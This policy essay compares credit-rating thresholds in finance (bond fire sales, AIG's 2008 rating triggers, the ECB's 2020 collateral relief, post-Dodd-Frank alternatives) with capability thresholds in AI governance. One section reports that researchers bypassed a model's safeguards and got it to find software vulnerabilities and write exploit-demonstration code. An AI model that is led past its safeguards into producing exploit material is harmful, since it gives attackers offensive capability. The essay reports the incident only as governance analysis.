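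When they also applied Ellul's method to the two groups separately, prices bounced back only where there had been bad news. They suggest that investors may have overreacted to the news and then corrected themselves. But the price comparison included only 67 companies without news, because most of these bonds hardly trade.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies dated the downgrade. Ellul and colleagues counted from the first downgrade by Moody's or S&P, while Ambrose and colleagues preferred the moment when a bond lost its last investment-grade rating from any of four agencies. By then the news was old and dealers had had time to prepare. When Ambrose and colleagues used only Moody's and S&P, the no-news bonds fell by a statistically significant 2.4%.

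The studies also differ less than they seem to, because Ellul's group narrowed its claim. *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market* (2009), a revised version, acknowledges in its abstract that many bonds show no strong price response, and reports that the falls and recoveries occurred among bonds that insurers were likely to be forced to sell. In the published version, Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2011) report that the effects appear larger when the insurance industry is in distress and other buyers are short of capital. A small average effect can therefore include a large effect on a minority of bonds. It remains hard to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of bad news, because serious trouble at a company both alarms investors and gives weak insurers a reason to sell.

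Later evidence also points to modest average effects:

- Chiang and Niehaus (2020), in *Correlated Trading by Life Insurers and Its Impact on Bond Prices*, found that life insurers do tend to sell the same bonds at the same time, especially downgraded ones. Prices fell in the quarter of the selling but did not rebound in the next, which suggests that the insurers were acting on real information.
- Momin, in *Rising from the Ashes*, did find a recovery, over six to seven months, as dealers gradually passed the bonds on to new investors.
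- Nanda, Wu and Zhou (2017), in *Investment Commonality across Insurance Companies*, found that investors charge for the risk in advance. When insurers' share of a bond was 22.5 percentage points higher, its yield spread was about 1.6% wider. On a spread of two percentage points that is only 0.03 points, though the effect was stronger near rating boundaries and during the 2008 crisis.

The effect may also have weakened. Moody's studied nearly 700 companies that lost investment grade between 2000 and 2020 and found smaller price reactions after 2010, according to Investment Executive's *When bond ratings slip, investors shrug*. In *Understanding what happens when “angels fall”*, European Central Bank staff Belloni, Helmersson and colleagues (2020) give one reason why forced sales do less damage than people fear. Index providers define investment grade differently, with some using the lowest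 of three ratings and others the middle one or the average. Many funds can also keep a bond for a while after it leaves their index. Investors therefore sell at different times, even though nearly all of them use a threshold called investment grade. Belloni and colleagues warn that this staggered selling might not help if many companies were downgraded at once.

### How AI developers and their customers could herd

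No AI law yet forces customers to drop a model that crosses a line. Suppose government purchasing rules, insurance policies and hospital contracts all accepted only models scoring below 50 on the same dangerous-capability test. A model whose score rose from 49 to 51 after an update would lose all those customers within weeks. Its developer could not easily replace them, because similar customers would be under the same rule, just as other insurers could not buy a bond that had been downgraded to junk. Even without a rule, some customers would herd because they trusted the score, and they would treat a model at 49 as being as safe as one at 10.

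Insurers and governments may well rely on outside assessments soon. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments write audit requirements into procurement and require frontier companies to have explicit insurance cover for AI risks. The audits they propose would examine a whole company over time and provide much more information than a single score. But a busy purchasing officer could still reduce the report to pass or fail, as many investors did with AAA ratings. Brundage and colleagues worry about audits becoming a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own methods, companies to be prevented from shopping for a friendly auditor, and conclusions to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. They note that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

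Developers have already copied each other's policies to some extent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds. Some of the resemblance is deliberate, because METR introduced the idea in 2023 and companies then adopted it one after another, partly through promises they made in Seoul.

The thresholds are similar but not identical. For biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help people with backgrounds such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI asks whether it could meaningfully help a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether its help to groups with low to medium resources would add to expected harm on a severe scale. As with the varying definitions of investment grade, these differences mean that one new finding would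 not necessarily put every developer over its line on the same day. A single legal definition would make companies easier to compare, but one finding could then put them all over the line at once.

### One flawed test or five

The measurement noise in the earlier example affects each developer separately, so some scores come out too high and others too low. A flaw in the test itself causes correlated errors, meaning errors that tend to happen together. If a biology test leaves out the laboratory step that models help with most, it will understate the danger of every model that takes it.

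Suppose five developers each have a model truly above a danger threshold, and any given test has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that makes such a model look safe. The developers could all use one test, or each could use a separate test whose flaws are independent of the others'.

| Models wrongly cleared | One shared test | Five separate tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 32.8% |
| One | 0% | 41.0% |
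| Two | 0% | 20.5% |
| Three | 0% | 5.1% |
| Four | 0% | 0.6% |
| All five | 20% | 0.03% |

If five models each have a 0.2 chance of being wrongly cleared, an average of one will be wrongly cleared whether they take separate tests or share one (5 × 0.2 = 1). The chance that all five are wrongly cleared is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000, with separate tests. With a shared test it is 1 in 5, or 625 times as high.

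The shared test is sometimes safer. It has an 80% chance of clearing no dangerous models, against 33% for the separate tests. If one unprotected model is as useful to a terrorist as five, the shared test is better. If the harm grows in proportion to the number of unprotected models, the expected harm is the same under both. Separate tests are better when the worst outcome is for all the dangerous models to be cleared at once, for example because customers would then have no properly protected model to switch to.

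Separate tests also expose mistakes. In the example, the five results have a 67% chance of disagreeing, and a developer then has a reason to check if its model is similar to the others but is the only one that looks safe. A shared test would give five matching results whether it worked or not, and people could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation.

Developers could get most of both benefits by giving every model all five tests and flagging any model with at least one alarming result. Each dangerous model would then have only a 0.03% chance of being missed. But there would be more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, five tests would flag it 23% of the time.

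These figures hold only if the tests are independent. Five tests that draw on the same questions, or on the same few biologists, could share a flaw. Some sharing is natural because good biology tests are expensive to make. METR notes that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with LAB-Bench, an open-source benchmark that any developer can run. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* page, SecureBio ran outside biological tests of that OpenAI product. If a few testers like SecureBio came to serve the whole industry, their mistakes would affect every developer, as Moody's and S&P's mistakes affected nearly every bond investor.

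### Three biological-risk decisions in mid-2025

In the summer of 2025, three leading developers reacted to the danger of biological weapons within about three months of each other.

| Company | Model and date | What the company concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | It had not determined whether the model needed the stricter protections, and applied them anyway |
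| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | It had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold, but treated it as High |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | The model had reached an early-warning level, which the company sets to give notice before the threshold itself |

None of the three companies had established that its model was over the biological-risk threshold, although people often describe them as having crossed it. Anthropic explained that its policy requires stricter safeguards unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. OpenAI called its own decision "a precautionary approach" in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a product that could browse the web and run code.

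The best evidence of imitation is that OpenAI's decision may not have followed a jump in capability. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* found that the product performed much like earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, and OpenAI had released o3 in April without the High classification. Between the two releases, Anthropic showed that a company could apply its stricter safeguards without proof that a model needed them and still sell the model. OpenAI then used similar reasoning.

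However, Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that the agent appeared riskier than earlier models on certain safety tests. It could also act on what it knew in ways that a question-and-answer test would miss. And OpenAI had seen the threshold approaching before Anthropic acted. According to METR, OpenAI described versions of its deep research tool without safeguards as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats in February, three months before the release of Claude Opus 4.

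Anthropic's decision also seems to have depended on its own models. Anthropic says in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it began preparing the safeguards when its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not yet need them, because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, it released the two together but kept Sonnet 4, the weaker model, on its ordinary safeguards. A company just following a trend would have had less reason to treat them differently.

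Parallel growth in capability therefore explains the timing better. The companies trained on similar data with similar methods and had drawn similar lines around help for people without expert training, so their models were likely to approach those lines within months of each other. Imitation may still have influenced how cautiously each company acted once it was unsure. Scores on a common test for all the companies' 2024 and 2025 models would help show how much capability had changed, and OpenAI's internal records from before May would show whether it had already planned to act without proof.

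Caution did spread afterwards. In August OpenAI explicitly followed the precedent of ChatGPT agent, giving gpt-5-thinking the same classification in almost the same words. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, recommended OpenAI's approach as a model for other developers.

This clustering did far less damage than a fire sale does, because the companies added safeguards and released their products. It was also easy to see, because each company announced its decision. If a shared flaw had instead led all three to conclude that their models were safely below the line, they would have announced nothing and the cluster would not have been visible.

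## Procyclical shocks when a rule bites hardest at the worst time

Forced selling does the most harm when buyers are already short of cash. Legal thresholds based on credit ratings tend to cause it at those times, because rating agencies downgrade many borrowers together in a recession. Finance regulators call a rule procyclical if it tends to amplify an upswing or a downturn.

In a downturn, the loop starts when a company or a bond loses value and an agency lowers its rating. The company's contracts may then require it to hand over collateral (cash or securities that protect the other side of a deal), or capital rules may push some banks and insurers to sell its bonds. The company loses cash or its bonds fall in price, which gives the agency a reason to downgrade again.

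If each dollar of loss causes another f dollars of loss through this loop, one initial dollar leads to a total loss of 1 + f + f² + …, which equals 1/(1 − f) when f is below 1. A loss of $1 billion grows to $1.25 billion at f = 0.2 and to $5 billion at f = 0.8. At f = 1 or more, the losses continue until the company fails or an outsider puts in money. A threshold makes f small for most companies and very large for those about to cross it.

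### AIG in September 2008

A subsidiary of American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets, sold credit default swaps, contracts that insure the buyer against losses on a bond or similar security. The swaps that caused the most trouble covered $78 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), many of them backed by mortgages.

Most of these contracts let AIG withhold collateral until the insured securities had lost a certain share of their value, and that share often depended on AIG's own rating. According to *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015), Goldman Sachs allowed a 4% loss as long as AIG's subsidiary had a rating in the AA range, and Société Générale allowed 8%, or less if the subsidiary's rating or the security's rating fell.

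Suppose AIG has sold a swap on $1 billion of securities with an 8% allowance. If the securities lose 7% of their value, AIG owes no collateral. If a downgrade then cuts the allowance to zero, AIG owes $70 million at once, although the securities are worth the same as the day before.

AIG had warned investors in August that, by its own estimate, a downgrade could lead to about $13.3 billion in collateral calls, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008). The feedback loop had already begun by then, as the generous AAA ratings of earlier years were being corrected. AIG's *Form 10-K* for 2008 reports that falling CDO prices and downgrades of the CDOs had forced the subsidiary to post another $5.9 billion in July and August.

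On Friday 12 September, S&P put AIG's AA− rating under review. AIG spent the weekend looking for new capital, but its shares had fallen from $22.76 to $12.14 in four days, and no investor made an offer it could act on in time. Late on Monday, S&P cut the rating by three steps, and Moody's and Fitch cut theirs by two. The table uses McDonald and Paulson's figures for the CDO swaps.

| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded ($bn) | Collateral posted ($bn) | Shortfall ($bn) |
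| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 June | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| 12 September | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 September (downgrades) | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| 16 September | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

Demands on these swaps rose by $8.6 billion between Friday and Monday. The downgrades probably caused only part of that rise, because the investment bank Lehman Brothers also failed that Monday and markets were falling. AIG estimated its immediate need at more than $20 billion, which included the subsidiary's other contracts and the cost of ending some of them early. Over the next fifteen days or so, the subsidiary had to find about $32 billion, partly because prices kept falling.

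On Tuesday, insurance regulators stopped AIG from borrowing from its insurance subsidiaries. This protected policyholders, but it cut off a source of cash on the day AIG needed it most. Other firms were refusing to deal with AIG even when it offered collateral. That night its board accepted a rescue from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which began with a loan of up to $85 billion. Government support available to AIG eventually reached $182.3 billion.

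Securities lending was another cause, alongside the rating triggers. AIG had lent out securities belonging to its life insurers and invested much of the cash it received in mortgage-related assets. Borrowers could return the securities and ask for their cash back, much as depositors do in a bank run, and on 15 September alone AIG paid out $5.2 billion. McDonald and Paulson put the losses at $21 billion or more on securities lending and more than $30 billion on the swaps.

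McDonald and Paulson tracked AIG's mortgage assets up to 2014 and found that some suffered permanent write-downs, although AIG's executives had argued that the assets would pay in full if everyone waited. The agencies therefore had good reason to downgrade AIG. The triggers made the crisis much faster by turning losses that might have emerged over years into a demand for cash within days.

### When a downgrade makes itself true

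Rating triggers make an honest agency's job difficult, because the rating changes the risk it is supposed to measure. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, S&P explained why it usually left triggers out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". It later changed its view.

*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models this problem with a company whose interest rate rises when its credit rating falls and whose shareholders decide when to default. The rating agency tries only to match its ratings to the true probability of default. Higher interest makes shareholders default sooner, so a low rating raises the probability of default, which makes the low rating accurate.

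In a simplified version with invented numbers, the agency gives a high rating to companies with less than a 5% chance of default. One company has a 2% chance of default if it pays the low interest rate that comes with a high rating, and a 12% chance if it pays the high interest rate that comes with a low rating. Either rating would be accurate once given. Manso calls the outcome with higher ratings the soft-rating-agency equilibrium and the one with lower ratings the tough-rating-agency equilibrium.

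Now suppose a mild recession raises the company's chance of default to 6% with low interest and 18% with high interest. The high rating is no longer accurate even with low interest, so the agency downgrades the company, and its chance of default jumps from 2% to 18%. The recession accounts for four points of the rise and the trigger for the other twelve.

The soft outcome is better for everyone in the model, because fewer companies go bankrupt. In one of Manso's worked cases, expected bankruptcy losses are about 10% of the company's asset value under the tough outcome and close to zero under the soft one. An agency could choose the soft outcome and still give accurate ratings. Manso suggests that a small fee from the company, paid for as long as it survives, would give the agency a reason to do so.

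Competition between rating agencies can make things worse. If a loan contract uses the lower of two ratings, both agencies end up rating harshly, because one harsh rating can raise the company's interest rate and make the other agency's generous rating inaccurate. Manso cites a check of fifty loan contracts with rating triggers, of which twenty used the lowest rating and twenty-two the highest.

Triggers don't always create a cliff, though. When the company's cash flow follows a geometric Brownian motion, a random process common in finance models, there is only one outcome and ratings change gradually. With a fixed interest rate, the feedback disappears. The model also assumes that agencies care about accuracy above all, which is hard to reconcile with their CDO ratings. AIG fits the model only in part, since its mortgage losses would have hurt it under any rating.

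### The ECB suspends the cliff

The European Central Bank lends to banks against collateral, and before the COVID-19 pandemic it generally accepted only assets rated BBB− or higher. A wave of downgrades would have made many assets ineligible. As Digital Journal explained at the time, banks might then have lent less and sold the downgraded debt, which would have weakened the economy further.

On 22 April 2020, the ECB (2020) announced that assets eligible as collateral on 7 April would stay eligible until September 2021 even if they were downgraded, as long as they were rated at least BB, two steps below the normal minimum. Asset-backed securities, which had a higher minimum of A−, could fall as far as BB+. The ECB said it wanted to avoid "potential procyclical dynamics".

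The bank lent less than an asset's market value, a reduction called a haircut, and it based the haircut for downgraded assets on their actual rating. In an invented example, a bank that could borrow €85 million against a €100 million bond rated BBB− might have been able to borrow €75 million after a downgrade to BB. Under the normal rule, it could have borrowed nothing.

This softened the cliff without removing it. Assets that fell below BB still lost their eligibility, and bonds that had been rated BB all along remained ineligible, although they were no riskier than bonds that had just fallen to BB. The measure's effect is also hard to isolate because the ECB introduced it alongside a broader package of easier lending terms. But the ECB had written the rule itself and could change it within weeks, so it could act before the worst downgrades came. AIG's contracts were with many different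 firms, and no single body could suspend them.

### What would the cycle be in AI?

A cycle in AI would more likely come from capability, investment and competition than from asset prices, because AI has no equivalent of a bond price that falls when a model crosses a threshold. A jump in capability attracts investors and pushes rivals to catch up, and the new investment pays for the training that produces the next jump. Safety is most at risk when dangerous capabilities are growing faster than safeguards and evaluators have the least time to examine each model.

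A fixed threshold could become too strict or too lax at the worst time. A capability jump could put many models over the threshold at once, so that evaluators run short and users lose access to several models together. Competition could also lead companies or governments to raise or waive the threshold.

Only loosening is procyclical in the strict sense, because it removes safeguards while the danger is growing. Tightening works against the boom, as a safety rule is meant to, although its timing can still do damage. A feedback loop like AIG's is also hard to find in tightening, because crossing a threshold does not make a model more dangerous, whereas a downgrade made AIG less able to pay its debts. Tightening is therefore likely to cause a single shock, though lost revenue could conceivably start a loop by leading the developer to cut its spending on safety.

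### Tightening: many models over the threshold at once

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold. They projected the total computation available for AI, estimated the share that would go to training released models, and used patterns from 2017 to 2023 to divide that share between large and small models. When they tested the method on 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell within its 90% ranges. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

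| Threshold | Actual, April 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | About 30 | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP (US states) | 2 | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |

These numbers overstate the regulators' workload because some of the models may never reach the European or American market, but they also leave out less prominent models and companies that may have duties because they modify someone else's model. Kumar and Manning warn that the growth could strain regulators' capacity. By contrast, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover about 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028.

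Growth at 10^26 since then appears slower than Kumar and Manning forecast. In mid-2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring counted only a handful of models above that threshold, well short of the forecast's low end of 12 for December. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were also below the threshold. This is weak evidence against the forecast because the law firm may have counted differently, but nothing suggests that models are crossing the threshold faster than expected.

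The forecast is for steady growth that a regulator can plan for, with about 17 models crossing 10^26 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028 at the median. The number of models crossing a capability threshold could rise much more sharply, because a better training method that spread through the industry might lift many models' scores within a few months.

Suppose evaluators can test three models a month and two normally arrive. If a jump sends them twelve in one month, they test three and nine wait. After that they clear only one more model a month than arrives, so the backlog lasts another nine months. If they could test four a month, eight would wait and the backlog would last another four months. A little spare capacity therefore shortens the backlog a lot, although it looks wasteful in normal times.

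Nobody has observed such a queue in AI regulation. The European and state laws described earlier don't make a release wait for an outside evaluator, so if many models crossed a threshold at once today, the result would mostly be paperwork. The closest case is the three biological-risk decisions of mid-2025, after which the developers still released their products. The queue would become a practical concern if a law required outside testing before release.

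### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Users suddenly lost access to leading models in June 2026, but no threshold caused it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms the order, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

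The order covered only some users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A few days' notice might have solved the verification problem.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. This is the company's account of a decision against it, and the government did not detail its concern in its letter.

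Anthropic's older models stayed available, so most users could switch to one of them. Security teams using Mythos 5 had no comparable Anthropic model to switch to, and a set of US organisations regained access only after the government approved it on 26 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the Commerce Department lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included reporting malicious activity, and that the department could reimpose the restrictions. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, so for a few days the public had no access to the newest models from two leading developers.

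Official discretion can produce as abrupt a stop as any threshold, with less warning. Anthropic complained that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on methods of bypassing safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a way to score each method's severity by how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily people could find and use it. If a government later suspended every model with a bypass above a fixed score, that score would become a capability threshold, and one newly discovered bypass that worked on several models could take them all offline on the same day.

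### Loosening: commitments that depend on rivals

Some company policies explicitly allow safeguards to depend on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

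Anthropic rewrote its policy more thoroughly, releasing version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February and version 3.3 in May. The rewritten policy makes recommendations for the whole industry and includes "competitor-contingent commitments", under which Anthropic follows those recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

The two clauses have different defaults when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until the company confirms that a rival has released a model without them. Anthropic's contingent commitments apply only once it is confident that rivals are keeping to the same standard. Developers can rarely see inside one another's companies, so Anthropic's version is more likely to leave a safeguard unused.

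Clauses like these can create the kind of feedback that Manso described. Suppose each of two developers values its safeguards at $30 million, because they prevent accidents and lawsuits. Keeping them costs $10 million if the rival keeps them too, but $50 million in lost customers if the rival drops them. Each developer then does best by matching its rival, so it is stable for both to keep their safeguards or for both to drop them. One careless release, or even a false report of one, could move the pair from the first outcome to the second. This is a conjecture about how companies would behave, and there is no public case of a developer using such a clause to weaken a model's safeguards.

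Companies have, however, weakened their written commitments and given competition as a reason. Firstpost, a news site, reported that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped a requirement to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities exceeded the company's safety controls. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

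*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argues that it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would complete the loop. A law that bound every developer equally would interrupt the loop, but SB 53 does so only partly, because developers can still rewrite their own frameworks.

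Governments could also respond to tightening by loosening the threshold. Kumar and Manning describe two options for a regulator facing too many models: expand its capacity and make duties lighter for less risky models, or exclude some models from the rules. Excluding models is cheaper and quicker. But the ECB relaxed its rule to stop a downturn from feeding on itself, whereas a regulator that excluded models during a capability jump would be relaxing its rule while the danger was still growing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the compute threshold can only rise, so officials could not undo such a change.

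Companies have loosened their policies, but they were still cautious with particular models in 2026. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos two months after removing its promise to pause, and OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August.

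## Why regulators moved away from rating thresholds, and what replaced them

In October 2010, two years after AIG's rescue, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published principles asking regulators in the major economies to take credit ratings out of their rules wherever they safely could. The FSB blamed rating thresholds written into rules for herding and for cliff effects that amplify a downturn. In a later review, the FSB (2014) added that investors had mistaken the use of ratings in law for an official "seal of approval", which gave firms less reason to learn to judge borrowers themselves.

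These complaints go beyond the inflated ratings of the years before 2008. Even perfectly accurate ratings would cause forced selling and leave banks little reason to keep their own analysts, so supervising the agencies more strictly while keeping the thresholds would not have solved these problems.

The European Commission made its case for moving away from rating thresholds in 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis, when governments suffered the worst downgrades. Moody's downgraded Portugal on 6 July 2011, and four Portuguese financial institutions were downgraded the next day. Agencies often cap the ratings of a country's banks and companies at the government's own rating, so one decision can push many borrowers towards a threshold together. The Commission also conceded that the European Central Bank's collateral rules, which relied on ratings, had arguably misled the banking industry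 about how much reliance was acceptable.

For contracts like AIG's, the FSB advised against using rating changes as automatic triggers for large collateral calls. It preferred frequent payments, ideally daily, that follow market prices. With daily payments, AIG would have handed over the $70 million in the earlier swap example gradually as prices dropped, and the downgrade would not have increased the amount it owed.

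The FSB advised regulators to remove references to ratings, but only once they had found alternatives they could safely put in place. The United States had already gone further.

### The American ban

In July 2010, Congress banned references to credit ratings in federal regulations through section 939A of the Dodd–Frank Act. The section gave agencies a year to find every such reference and told them to replace those references with their own standards. It made no exception for rules where an agency could not find a good substitute.

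According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Ratings* (2011), most of the references to credit ratings in the Federal Reserve's rules were in its capital requirements. The report also says that a replacement should pick up differences in risk, respond quickly to news, give the same answer at every bank, cost small banks little and create no new loopholes.

These aims conflict. A detailed analysis of each bond detects more risk, but small banks can't afford it and two analysts may disagree. A simple rule is cheap and consistent, but it groups assets with different risks, which gives banks a reason to hold the riskiest in each group. Ratings had been a cheap compromise because somebody else did the analysis and everyone saw the same result. Many of the roughly 25 organisations and firms that wrote to the Federal Reserve about its options were worried about the ban. Some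 expected regulators to find no workable alternative and fall back on one uniform charge for each type of asset.

Supervisors could not take over the agencies' work either, because, as the Federal Reserve acknowledged, they generally lacked the resources to rate individual assets regularly across hundreds of institutions. The remaining options were the banks' own judgement, a formula, or a score from another outside body, and American regulators used all three.

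### The bank's own judgement

In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), whose 1936 ruling had stopped banks from buying speculative bonds, still used ratings to define "investment grade". A bond qualified if two recognised agencies placed it in their top four categories, or one agency if only one had rated it. If a bond was unrated, the bank had to decide whether the bond was of equivalent quality.

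The OCC's *Alternatives to the Use of External Credit Ratings* (2012) replaced the rating threshold with a test that banks apply themselves. A security is investment grade if its issuer has "an adequate capacity to meet financial commitments" for the security's expected life. The bank must conclude that the risk of default is low and that it can expect full repayment on time. It may still consult ratings, but a rating in the top four categories no longer determines whether a security qualifies.

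The OCC kept the threshold, and a bank still may not buy a bond that fails the test. But each bank now decides for itself whether a bond passes, so a downgrade by a rating agency no longer has to make the bond ineligible everywhere on the same day. In practice the change may be smaller than this suggests. The OCC said it did not intend to alter the substance of the standard, and banks that start from the same ratings will often reach the same conclusion at about the same time.

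Banks objected mainly to the work involved, especially for small institutions. The OCC replied that banks should never have relied on a rating alone and that most probably had the necessary processes already. It refused to exempt securities that banks already owned, since some would not mature for 30 years, but gave banks until January 2013 to check their holdings.

Other agencies wrote their own tests. The credit-union regulator, the NCUA, uses almost the same definition of investment grade but adds that the issuer must be able to pay "even under adverse economic conditions". The Securities and Exchange Commission, whose 1975 rule had tied dealers' capital to ratings, now lets dealers decide whether a security carries a "minimal amount of credit risk", using factors such as the yield investors demand, default statistics and outside research. Congress had asked for uniform standards as far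 as feasible, but a bond could now pass at one institution and fail at another because the tests differ or because two analysts interpret the same accounts differently.

### A formula for securitised debt

Judgement was less attractive for securitised debt, where banks had relied on ratings most and understood the products least. Since regulators finalised new capital rules in 2013, many American banks have instead used a formula to calculate the capital requirement for this debt. The eCFR's *Simplified supervisory formula approach (SSFA) and the gross-up approach* lets a bank use the formula only if it has the data to fill in the inputs accurately.

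The calculation starts from the loans in the pool. K_G is the average capital requirement a bank would face if it held those loans directly, which is 8% for ordinary corporate loans. W is the share of the pool in serious trouble, mainly loans at least 90 days overdue. Together they give an adjusted requirement for the pool:

K_A = (1 − W) × K_G + 0.5 × W

A tranche begins to lose money when losses in the pool reach a share A, and is wiped out when they reach D. If A is at least K_A, the capital required per dollar of the tranche is

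K = p·K_A × [e^(−(A − K_A)/(p·K_A)) − e^(−(D − K_A)/(p·K_A))] / (D − A)

where p is a constant that regulators set at 0.5 for ordinary securitisations. A higher p means more capital. The requirement can't fall below 1.6% of the holding, and it reaches 100% for tranches that would absorb the pool's first losses.

Suppose a bank holds $100 million of a tranche that absorbs losses between 12% and 20% of a pool of corporate loans.

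| Share of the pool in serious trouble (W) | Capital required on $100m |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | $15.9m |
| 2% | $22.6m |
| 4% | $30.3m |
| 6% | $38.8m |

Under the formula, each extra percentage point of troubled loans adds about $3 million to $4 million to the capital requirement. Under Basel II, a downgrade from BBB− to BB+ added $20 million at once. The requirement now rises gradually as more loans become troubled, and no outside announcement makes it jump for every holder on the same day.

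The formula that replaced ratings has a weakness that ratings did not have. Two pools of corporate loans have the same K_G even if one contains much weaker companies, because the American rules require 8% capital on ordinary corporate loans regardless of quality. The formula reflects the difference only after borrowers stop paying, whereas a rating agency could in principle have anticipated it. Overdue loans also increase in a recession, so the requirement is still procyclical, though it rises gradually.

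Regulators choose the numbers that set the level of the slope, so those numbers are a target for lobbying. If p were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the bank in the example with 2% of loans in trouble would need $16.2 million instead of $22.6 million. The minimum requirement was controversial from the start, according to a briefing on the legal site Mondaq. More recently the Structured Finance Association, an industry group, has urged regulators to update a calibration that dates from the financial crisis. It may have a good case, because regulators set the numbers when losses on securitised debt were recent. But the public would find a change in a constant much harder to follow than a change in which ratings count.

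### Another outside score

American regulators turned to the country risk classifications of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for the debt of foreign governments. These classifications grade countries from 0 to 7 and help set the price of export insurance. Using them removes a conflict of interest, because governments don't pay the OECD for their grades as issuers pay rating agencies, but it doesn't remove the cliff. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* gives a government graded 3 a 50% risk weight and one graded 4 a 100% risk weight, so when a government's grade worsens from 3 to 4, a bank's capital requirement on $100 million of its debt doubles from $4 million to $8 million.

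The Basel Committee, which writes the international bank capital standards, kept agency ratings as well. Under its final post-crisis rules, a country may let banks use a rating as a "starting point" for the risk weight, but the bank must also do its own analysis of the borrower at least once a year. If it finds more risk than the rating implies, it must move the borrower to a higher risk category, by at least one step. It may never use its own analysis to move a borrower to a lower one. Countries that ban ratings from their rules, as the United States does, use a separate method.

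| Rating of the borrowing bank | Risk weight | Capital required on $100m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAA to AA− | 20% | $1.6m |
| A+ to A− | 30% | $2.4m |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 50% | $4m |
| BB+ to B− | 100% | $8m |
| Below B− | 150% | $12m |

A one-step fall from BBB− to BB+ still doubles the requirement. The one-way check would reduce this jump if it worked as intended, because a bank that had already spotted trouble at a BBB− borrower would be holding $8 million before the downgrade. But spotting trouble early means holding $4 million more capital, so the bank has a reason not to look closely unless its supervisor checks.

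Several national central banks in the euro area grade companies themselves, and French banks may use the Banque de France's grades in place of a rating agency's when they calculate their capital requirements. This suits an institution that already has detailed information about local firms, but it would be hard to do for thousands of foreign bonds.

### Slow progress and second thoughts about banks' models

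By 2012 the leaders of the G20 economies were calling for faster progress. The FSB's *Roadmap and workshop for reducing reliance on CRA ratings* (2012) gave national authorities until mid-2014 to propose alternatives, and banks and investors until the end of 2015 to start using them. When the FSB reviewed its members' plans in May 2014, it found that very few contained any alternative standard, and it expected most firms to miss the deadline. The United States had made the most comprehensive changes. Some other countries were waiting for the Basel Committee to act first.

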